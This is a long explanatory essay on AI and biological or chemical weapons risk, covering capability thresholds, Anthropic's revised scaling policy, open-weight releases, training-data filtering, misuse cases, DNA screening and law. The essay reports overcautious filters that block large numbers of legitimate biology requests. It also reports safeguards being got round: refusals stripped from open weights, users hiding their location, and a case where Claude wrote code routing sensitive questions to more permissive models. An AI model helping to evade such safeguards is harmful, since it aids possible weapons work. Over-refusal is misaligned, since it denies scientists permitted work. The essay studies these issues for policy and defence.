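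This is another form of rule-out standard, since a one-in-ten chance of serious help would be enough. It would still rest on opinions that nobody could test against real attacks. The paper presents it as a goal for further research and reports that a group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union's AI Act.

Raman and colleagues accept imperfect thresholds while data are limited, so they would be less willing to wait. Both positions make sense if stricter responses require stronger evidence. A rough common threshold is good enough to require filters and account checks, because a developer can relax them later. Banning a model's release requires better evidence than anyone now has in biology, except perhaps for open weights, because a developer can't take them back.

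### What is left of the promise to pause

A threshold's effect also depends on what a developer does if it reaches the threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that general commitment on February 24, 2026.

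The company gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other developers and governments to act. Federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

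An example with invented figures shows when that last argument works. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers are spread evenly across five companies with equally capable models. One company's safeguards fail to stop 1 percent of its attackers, and the others' fail to stop 2 percent, so 18 attackers get help in total. If the careful company pauses and its users move to the rivals, the number rises to 20. But if only the careful company's model is capable enough to help attackers, two get help when the company releases it and none when it pauses. Pausing without the others is therefore most useful for a company with a clear lead.

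Anthropic's new commitments partly follow this logic. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk but it has not yet done so itself. However, both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model could cross CB-1 and CB-2 without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but its managers at the time would decide.

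Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that cross CB-1. So its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are now points at which it adds safeguards, rather than limits it has promised not to cross. A finding of "not crossed" therefore matters less to the company's business, which could make the company more candid in its assessments. The change also removes the main incentive to have safeguards ready before a model is finished, an incentive Anthropic counts among the successes of its old policy.

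Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise to pause, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready for Claude Opus 4 and the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its own rules. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that the case for such policies depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. A critic then argued that the earlier policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

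## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic can postpone some decisions about a hosted model because it can later tighten a filter or shut the service down. A developer that publishes weights has to make those decisions before release. Afterward, it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the refusals it trained into the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release therefore matters more.

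Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for hosted ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 attackers want a certain ability. If the model is hosted, filters and account checks stop 95 of them, but if it is open, all 100 get the ability. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test the most that a skilled team could get the model to do with access to the weights, as well as testing the model as released. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so it is partly a developer's account of its own duties.

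The framework allows for options between publishing a model and withholding it. Citing dual-use risks, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3. It then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publishing weights is irreversible even when the release is staged, so the earlier stages protect people only if the developer is prepared to stop before publishing them.

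### What open weights are good for

Some safety research, such as work on how a model stores what it knows, requires direct access to the parameters. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a language that big companies neglect can adapt the model themselves.

Open weights also limit the power of a few companies and governments to decide who may use AI. When Anthropic shut off Fable, every user lost it at once. Nobody could cut off all the users of an open model that way, which protects a hospital that relies on the model but also makes an attacker harder to stop.

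Managed access can preserve some of the benefits of open release. It lets vetted researchers study a model that the public can't download, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs its own copy. Users lose much less from a delay than from a ban, because they still have the previous open model while they wait. If the delay is six months, they lose only whatever the new model would have added during that time.

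### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Since users can undo safeguards that a developer adds after training, some researchers try to keep models from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, including one trained on all the data. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Fewer than one in ten documents were flagged. The researchers removed all of these for the strictest version, but for a less strict one they used a second program late in training to put harmless documents back. The second program used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

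The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On one test of knowledge related to biological threats, they did no better than chance. The team then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given their safeguards after training.

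The filtered models could still answer a question if it came with a summary of a relevant paper that supplied the missing information. This is a serious gap in filtering now that agents can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model's help. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because AI didn't help novices who already had the key paper.

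Filtering also seems to suppress factual knowledge better than behavior. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues went beyond filtering and trained models on false information about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores on the test.

O'Brien and colleagues' results come from small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The original questions were also easy to guess. Someone who always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The researchers admit that 300 million tokens of retraining is not much. They expect that an attacker would find assembling good data harder than the retraining, and note that the harmless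 dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. This made the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents made it only as good as one trained with about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but Reflection's Beam has about 280 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

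Filtering out medicine left the models scoring around chance on medical exams, but they kept their knowledge of biology. A filter meant to prevent misuse would have to separate the virology that vaccine researchers need from the virology an attacker would want, which is much harder than separating medicine from biology.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way to gather unwanted knowledge in one part of a model and then delete that part, but it uses tiny models and topics such as Spanish. *DETER* (2026) reports that this approach can beat filtering when the labels on the data are unreliable. It also cites evidence that safeguards against retraining have often looked durable only because testers didn't try hard enough to remove them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends such tests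 to protein models, whose makers often publish the weights.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection to filtering, arguing that a filter that can remove a field of science can also remove a historical event or an opinion. It cites reports that Chinese developers already filter out "problematic" information before training. Openness about filters would help, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading companies that mentioned filtering gave no precise details about what they removed or how well it worked. A developer could publish the categories it filters without publishing the removed documents.

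### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its two open gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained a copy to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology, with access to the web and data from experts. They assumed the attacker would be a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

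The retrained copy beat OpenAI's o3 by one percentage point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model from China. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained copy was too.

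This is a much better way to test an open model than counting how often the released version refuses. But the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had outscored 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology. OpenAI had also recently treated ChatGPT Agent as High, as a precaution, so the open model was probably not far below the threshold. And the team could use only the training methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

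Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give rival open models. Their comparison therefore underestimates what the rivals could do and exaggerates the retrained model's lead. Without the extra training, gpt-oss had a close open rival on most of the tests.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, so the cut seems to have had little effect. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything they could find, because a fact that appears in 100 documents still appears in about 50 after the data are halved.

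### Open models in 2026

By November 2026, open models scored well above humans on SecureBio's tests. Reflection ran the tests on 13 open models, including its own model, Beam.

| Test | Human experts | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% | 52% |
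| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% |

These are a developer's own tests, and on most of them the experts answered only questions in their specialties. Even so, the gaps are large. On a separate chemistry test, the open models scored between 59 and 78 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. But multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about large-scale production, where Aum's chemical program failed.

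Most of these models also refuse few high-risk biology requests. When Reflection gave them 398 such requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent, Beam 65 percent and gpt-oss 61 percent, while none of the other ten refused more than 36 percent. Beam still answered 97 percent of harmless requests. These differences matter less for an attacker who can modify the weights than for a casual user.

Reflection also concluded from its planning trial with 20 novices that neither Beam nor its rival Kimi K3 gives novices material help with a biological weapon. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. If a model seriously helped one novice in ten, a group of ten would still have a 35 percent chance of including nobody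 it helped.

### Dangerous compared with what?

The case for openness often rests on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked anyone who called open models dangerous to name a threat, describe the risk and defenses that would exist without open models, and then show what the models added. Few studies had done this. In biology, researchers had often shown that a model gave out worrying information without checking whether it was already on the internet. The criticism was fair in early 2024, when the first controlled studies had found little or no uplift.

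The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a similar view that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Open models now outscore experts on tests of practical biology, which is a reason to revisit the NTIA's conclusion. But President Trump rescinded the executive order that commissioned the NTIA's report, and his administration encouraged developers to publish open models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

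Companies now use marginal risk to justify releasing their models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with gpt-oss and other models, and concludes that releasing it is unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss and 11 newer models. Each comparison may be sound, but every release that is slightly more capable than existing models raises the baseline for the next one, and no company is accountable for the total increase in risk.

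The argument also doesn't apply to the first developer to openly release a model with a dangerous ability, and that developer's decision matters far more than those of later developers. Tse and colleagues therefore want the most demanding tests and an outside audit for any open model more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them.

### Four months

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in testing and withholds the weights, a rival may still publish a model with the same ability a few months later, and a better threshold wouldn't prevent that. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the institute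 had estimated the lag at about three months.

The lag in biology could be different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking, as of October 2026. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, argues that the real lag is almost twice what public tests show, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, cites a range of three to seven months and adds that the simple set-ups used for such comparisons leave out software that makes models more useful.

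The virology scores are compatible with a lag of well under a year, though they are only a rough guide. GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent in April 2026, and Beam matched that figure by November. But Beam answered only the text questions, from a newer version of the test, so the two models may not be equally capable.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why a permanent limit is hard to maintain. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. If an ability costs $100m to reach today and the price falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.2m after four years. A government that began by watching a few large companies would end up watching thousands of small ones, which would be more intrusive and less effective. Toner is replying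 to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

Toner accepts that the danger is real and thinks defenders should use the adaptation buffer to prepare. She supports short, targeted delays to lengthen the buffer and better forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

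The average lag of four months is short compared with the time defenses have taken so far. The first COVID-19 vaccine reached the British public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 included rules on screening DNA orders, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the United States still had no federal screening requirement. That gap of about 27 months is nearly seven times the average lag. Screening is the better comparison because officials can introduce it during the lag, while work on a vaccine against a new pathogen can't start until someone has identified the pathogen.

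The buffer can also begin before the first closed model has the ability. Toner argued that it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system, released in February 2025, was "on the cusp" of giving such help. Anyone who took the statement seriously had 21 months' warning by November 2026, about five times the average lag between closed and open models. Early warning may therefore give defenders more time than any delay a developer is likely to accept.

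### Who has to wait?

How much time a delay gains depends on which other developers also delay. In a hypothetical example, developer A could release a model with a dangerous ability in January. Developer B, in the same country, could do so in March, and developer C, in another country, in June. A fourth developer, too small to be part of any agreement, catches up the following January. Defenders start work at once and need 24 months.

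| Who waits | First open release | Time gained | Months of open access before the defense is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None | 24 |
| A | March | 2 months | 22 |
| A and B (one country) | June | 5 months | 19 |
| A, B and C (all major developers) | The following January | 12 months | 12 |

Suppose each month of open access before the defense is ready causes an expected loss of $30m, and each month without the open model costs its users $10m. Each month gained is worth $20m, so the delay is worth $40m if only A waits and $240m if all three do. If the two figures were reversed, any delay would do more harm than good, and the most harm if all three waited. The number of developers that wait determines how much a delay matters, but not whether it is worthwhile. Agreements also have costs, since someone must negotiate them and check that everyone complies.

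If developer A holds its model back for a year but developer B releases an equivalent one after two months, the public gains only those two months to prepare defenses, and A may lose users to B for the other ten. A more sensible promise would be to wait until the defenses are ready or someone else publishes an equivalent model, whichever comes first. Someone would have to judge what counts as equivalent, and a rival could use a generous definition as an excuse to publish.

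Limits in one country alone currently look weak. Eight of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison come from Chinese companies. If Reflection had held back Beam, the best score by an open model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would have fallen only from 61 percent to 60.7 percent, because China's GLM-5.2 was already available. An American rule would gain more time if it covered an ability that no open Chinese model had yet matched. An agreement among all major developers would gain the most time, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one leading Chinese company accepts some delay. Even that agreement would stop working once training became cheap enough for developers outside it.

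## What can still be done after release?

The developer of a hosted model can still control its use after release, and DNA synthesis companies, health agencies and the police can act even when a model's weights are public. An attacker would face these safeguards roughly in order, from the first question to a chatbot to the release of a chemical or biological agent.

Researchers know much less about how well these measures work than about what models can do. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members run many of the filters, says the effects of many safeguards it lists need more research.

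### Filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, which are separate programs that read questions and answers and block those in a forbidden category. Staff or software may also review an account's activity over several weeks. Only refusals and classifiers act before the user has the answer, and closing an account after a review can't take back information the user already has.

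Several layers of safeguards are better than one. According to *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), earlier tests consistently found that each layer is insufficient alone. How much extra layers help depends on whether they miss the same requests. If refusals, classifiers and account reviews each miss 10 percent of harmful requests independently, only 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three judge a request by its wording, a harmful request that reads like ordinary science may get past them all, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10 percent. An extra layer therefore helps most when it uses different evidence, such as who the user is.

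### Five cases at Anthropic

The best public evidence on filters and monitoring comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic believes no other private company had published evidence that its platform might have been misused for biological weapons. In all five cases, people hid which country they were in because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

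| Research | What the filter did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Blocked a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help with data and planning, from weak models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Let the work through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
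| Animal venoms | Let most of the work through | A catalog of toxins and a program for designing new ones |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of the work through | Research help and quarterly progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the filter stopped every request for help with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway, because the research could have made the virus more dangerous and was due to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. In May 2026 it banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The chikungunya research continued, and the platform later sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described as a remedy for excessive refusals.

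The bird flu case is better evidence that filters can work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The filter reduced the quality of the help but didn't end the project. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and much lower than a stronger model would have given. The estimate is the company's own, but it fits what is publicly known about the two models.

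The filter let the other three projects through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. The orthopoxvirus application dealt with weakening a virus, and the venom project aimed at new painkillers and antidepressants. A filter strict enough to stop these projects would also block a great deal of medical research.

### What does detection prove?

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these researchers meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries because they are working scientists. It says the cases are evidence that state-linked researchers are using Claude covertly for dual-use work, but don't show that an attack is imminent.

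Hiding one's country is also weak evidence of a bad purpose. A scientist in a country without access has to do this to use Claude, even for cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Sincere researchers may also be helping to develop weapons without knowing it. Anthropic cites the Soviet program Biopreparat, where thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI company may therefore read every message and judge the user's intentions correctly, but still misjudge what the work is for.

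Anthropic's five cases also can't show how much it missed. A company could estimate this in the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by comparing two independent counts. If a filter finds 20 suspicious projects, a separate check of accounts finds 15, and ten appear in both, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two methods have found 25 different projects between them and have probably missed about five. But people careful enough to avoid one method probably avoid the other too, in which case the methods have missed more than five. Neither method covers people who use a rival's model or a downloaded one, so a drop in suspicious requests may mean that people have given up or that they have switched to one of those models.

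Monitoring can still reveal things governments would not otherwise learn. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in the progress reports, and that instruction showed Anthropic what the reports were meant to hide. Grant applications also usually come months or years before laboratory results, so a ban that comes too late to stop the writing may still leave time for diplomats or police to act on the research.

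This visibility depends on keeping records. Hospitals and drug companies may have good reasons to want an AI company to store nothing, but Anthropic now argues that AI companies need to retain some data to identify misuse in biology. Better detection therefore leaves some legitimate customers with less privacy.

### Managed access and withdrawal

Anthropic's filter let three projects through, and the company concludes from them that trusted user programs are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". A classifier assesses only the request, not the person who sent it. The company already restricts some abilities on this basis. In August 2026 it said that protein design wasn't generally available in its most capable model, Axios reported.

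The reasoning is sound but limited, and the five cases are weak support for checking credentials. At least some of these people worked at real laboratories and had credible scientific reasons for their questions, so a check on qualifications alone might well have approved them. To exclude them, a company also has to judge their institutions and governments, which is closer to foreign policy than to biology, and it will turn away ordinary scientists from the same countries.

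In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, describes the goal as managed access, "not blanket prohibitions". Developers would define precisely who counts as a legitimate user and make sure those people get the most powerful tools. Managed access can therefore expand what scientists may do as well as restrict it. A company that restricts its public model but approves hardly anyone has adopted only the restrictions.

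Withdrawing a model is simpler, because it cuts off every user, including those the company has never noticed. But it achieves little if a substitute remains. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the bird flu researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. Withdrawal makes the most sense for the first model with a dangerous ability, before rivals or open models have matched it. Even then, every legitimate user loses the model too, as happened when Anthropic shut off Fable.

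### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences, and may also check the customer. The comparison can miss variants of harmful proteins, a weakness that AI made worse. *The Paraphrase Project* summarizes a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, in which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available protein design software could produce variants that the screening tools of the time could not reliably detect.

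Microsoft's summary, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), reports that thousands of variants went undetected. After the repair, the tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The size of the improvement can't be calculated from these figures, because the first is a count without a total and the second covers only the most dangerous sequences. Donlon adds that the variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the actual proteins would behave. Some of the 3 percent that the tools missed might be harmless.

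The repair required cooperation between organizations that had no authority over one another. Microsoft's researchers found the problem, the suppliers of the screening software had to change their products, and four commercial DNA companies helped test and improve them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, describes the repair as an effort across several sectors. Wittmann and Horvitz wrote a first technical report in October 2023, and the *Science* paper appeared in October 2025, after the companies had deployed the fix.

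This was a success for measures taken after release. Nobody had to withdraw the design software, and scientists kept using it. The case was also fortunate, because the people who found the weakness wanted to fix it and nobody is known to have exploited it first. The next generation of design tools may open another gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once new organisms become easy to design, though it acknowledges that today's AI is well short of making this possible.

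A repair protects people only where companies install it. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most screening as voluntary, with standards that vary between suppliers. Average screening quality is therefore a poor measure of protection, because a customer turned away by a careful company can try a careless one. Harvard's Belfer Center wants every supplier to screen orders and verify customers, with a central system that can connect orders placed with different companies. It also wants suppliers to report customers who fail the checks. This may matter as much as the detection rate, because declining an order only delays the customer, while reporting one match to the authorities may start an investigation.

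Screening also reaches only people who buy DNA from a supplier. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, on extending customer checks to companies that sell equipment for making DNA. The 2023 executive order, since rescinded, encouraged such checks.

### Noticing an outbreak

If all of this fails, health agencies have to notice the outbreak, and noticing it early matters a great deal because vaccines and drugs take so long. When cases double every five days, a system that raises the alarm at a tenth as many cases does so about 17 days earlier.

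How to get that notice depends on the pathogen. A RAND study of resilience describes three scenarios that would strain a country's defenses in different ways:

- In the fast scenario, a lethal disease spreads between people more quickly than officials can distribute countermeasures.
- In the silent scenario, the pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms.
- In the saturating scenario, the pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment.

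Doctors who report unusual illnesses would give useful warning of a fast outbreak but would notice a silent one far too late. Routine genetic sampling of sewage or air could catch the silent outbreak if it were set up beforehand. Isolating patients would help against a fast outbreak but much less against a pathogen that also persists in soil or water. A government that prepares for only one of these threats could spend a lot of money and still be unprepared for the others.

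War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that defense should start with the ability to counter pandemics of viruses scientists already know. Its author, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent a new one from scratch. However, the author thinks AI can help people alter viruses to evade existing drugs, so relying on a stockpile of today's drugs would be risky.

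### What forecasters thought safeguards would achieve

No one can run an experiment to test how much these measures together reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which was the largest of its kind at the time. It collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

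Forecasters estimated how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for several hypothetical situations.

| Situation | Median expert forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
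| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent figure should be compared with the 1.25 percent figure, because the institute asked about safeguards only in the influenza situation. In that situation, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of the increase.

This result partly supports both camps because the package combines several kinds of measures. Leading developers would have to keep their weights closed, which is a decision about release. They would also have to make their models' safeguards hard to get around, which takes work before release and monitoring after it. The major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders, which doesn't involve the models.

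The combined figure can't show how much of the reduction comes from limits on models and how much from screening. If each independently removed two-thirds of the added risk, one-ninth would remain, and the forecast would be about 0.4 percent. With only one of them, it would be about 0.6 percent. But the experts could also have reached 0.4 percent by expecting screening to remove nearly all the added risk and limits on models to remove almost none, or the reverse.

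The 0.4 percent forecast also depends on a package of policies that governments and companies haven't adopted as of late 2026. Open models now outscore experts on tests of practical virology, and DNA screening is still mostly voluntary.

The 1.5 percent figure calls for even more caution. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied that the risk had risen fivefold. But forecasters in the institute's later survey still started from 0.3 percent, and they lowered that estimate after seeing the Active Site trial. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions. It still suggests that a high score on a virology test is a weaker sign of danger than the first group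 had assumed. Parry and colleagues add that the forecasts moved much closer together once people had seen the trial and one another's answers, though this doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate.

### RAND's nine measures

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) is the most complete plan for combining measures. It covers the steps an attacker would take from the first idea to a finished weapon and proposes nine measures to make the process harder.

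| Aim | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open models, and managed access |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of model use; shared warnings between companies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing an attack to its source, rapid outbreak response |

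Only the first group is mainly about models, and part of it, such as safeguards for open models, has to be in place before release. The plan is designed for worst-case events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra, the plan's lead author, said in an October podcast from RAND (2026) that COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, while the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. A plan built around chemical attacks or anthrax would put less weight on stopping transmission.

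The measures are meant for different attackers. Limits on information and materials may stop a person with little money or training. Guerra told RAND that safeguards on models wouldn't by themselves slow a sophisticated state program, but that early detection and a good chance of being identified might deter it. This is sensible, but identification deters attackers only if governments respond once they know who was responsible for an attack, and no laboratory method can guarantee that they will.

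Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reproduces the plan's argument for shared warnings. Someone who consults several models and buys from several suppliers may look suspicious only to someone who can see the whole pattern. If four companies each saw a different sign that 1 in 100 innocent customers would show, and the signs were independent, only 1 innocent customer in 100 million would show all four. In practice the signs aren't independent, because a virologist who asks about viruses also orders viral DNA and buys the equipment to study it. Pooled data would probably flag many virologists, and someone would have to tell them apart from attackers.

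RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build, and that governments shouldn't wait until the danger is undeniable. The measures that need new institutions are the best candidates for early investment. Filters need it least, because a company can tighten an existing one within days. Sharing warnings requires legal agreements and a body that every participant trusts with sensitive data. Early warning requires regular sampling before there is anything to find, tracing an attack requires reference data and trained laboratories, and rapid response requires factories and staff on standby. Several of the measures lose much of their effect if the United States acts alone.

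The plan is based on reasoning about where obstacles would help, and it has not yet been shown to work in practice. In May 2026, RAND and the organization Helena brought together 15 specialists to turn an earlier set of proposals into practical plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* records that one of their tasks was to identify ways to measure success. Until those exist, a government could fund all nine measures without knowing which worked.

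### What do safeguards cost researchers?

Little published data exists on how much AI models' refusals have delayed research. Developers much more commonly report how often their models refuse harmful requests. The clearest admission comes from Anthropic, which said its filters made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology.

Reflection's Beam failed to answer about 3 percent of harmless requests, which is one of the few numbers available. Harmful requests are so rare that even a low error rate falls almost entirely on legitimate users. If a company receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm, a filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful questions and wrongly stops 3 percent of the rest will block nine or ten harmful questions and about 30,000 harmless ones. That is some 3,000 mistaken refusals for each correct one. Many of these will delay a scientist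 only for the minute it takes to rephrase the question, but others will stop a project, and we can't tell from the total how many.

Vetting replaces thousands of small interruptions with one large one. The paperwork is about the same for everyone, so it burdens small laboratories more. If approval takes 40 hours of work, it uses about 0.04 percent of a year's labor in a laboratory of 50 people and about 1.1 percent in a laboratory of two. A large drug company can hire someone to handle it, but a new group at a poor university may give up and use an open model instead.

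Proposals to track designs have the same problem. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, suggest that design software attach a signed record to each sequence, so that a DNA supplier could see where it came from and whether anyone had altered the record. This could help honest customers by answering a supplier's questions in advance. They consider the technology mature and the other obstacles more serious. Nobody yet runs a shared system for the records, the requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and few institutions have the staff to read the records and act on them.

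Developers could measure how much these safeguards hinder legitimate research. They could give one group of vaccine researchers the filtered model and another the unfiltered one under managed access, then compare how much work each group finished. Moulange proposes a similar approach for testing how much AI benefits defenders. Developers could also publish how many applicants they approve, how long approval takes and how many rejected applicants prove legitimate on appeal. Without such figures, a company can't tell whether a stricter filter is worth the medical research it would hinder.

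## What does the law require?

Companies chose most of the thresholds, filters and checks described so far, but some duties are now law. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these laws sets a fixed limit on a model's chemical or biological capabilities.

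A "safety law" may require developers to publish a safety policy, test their models, or keep them below a fixed limit, or it may create a power to stop a release. A developer that only has to publish a policy can write one that permits almost anything, and if the law also requires tests, the developer may still be free to release the model whatever the results.

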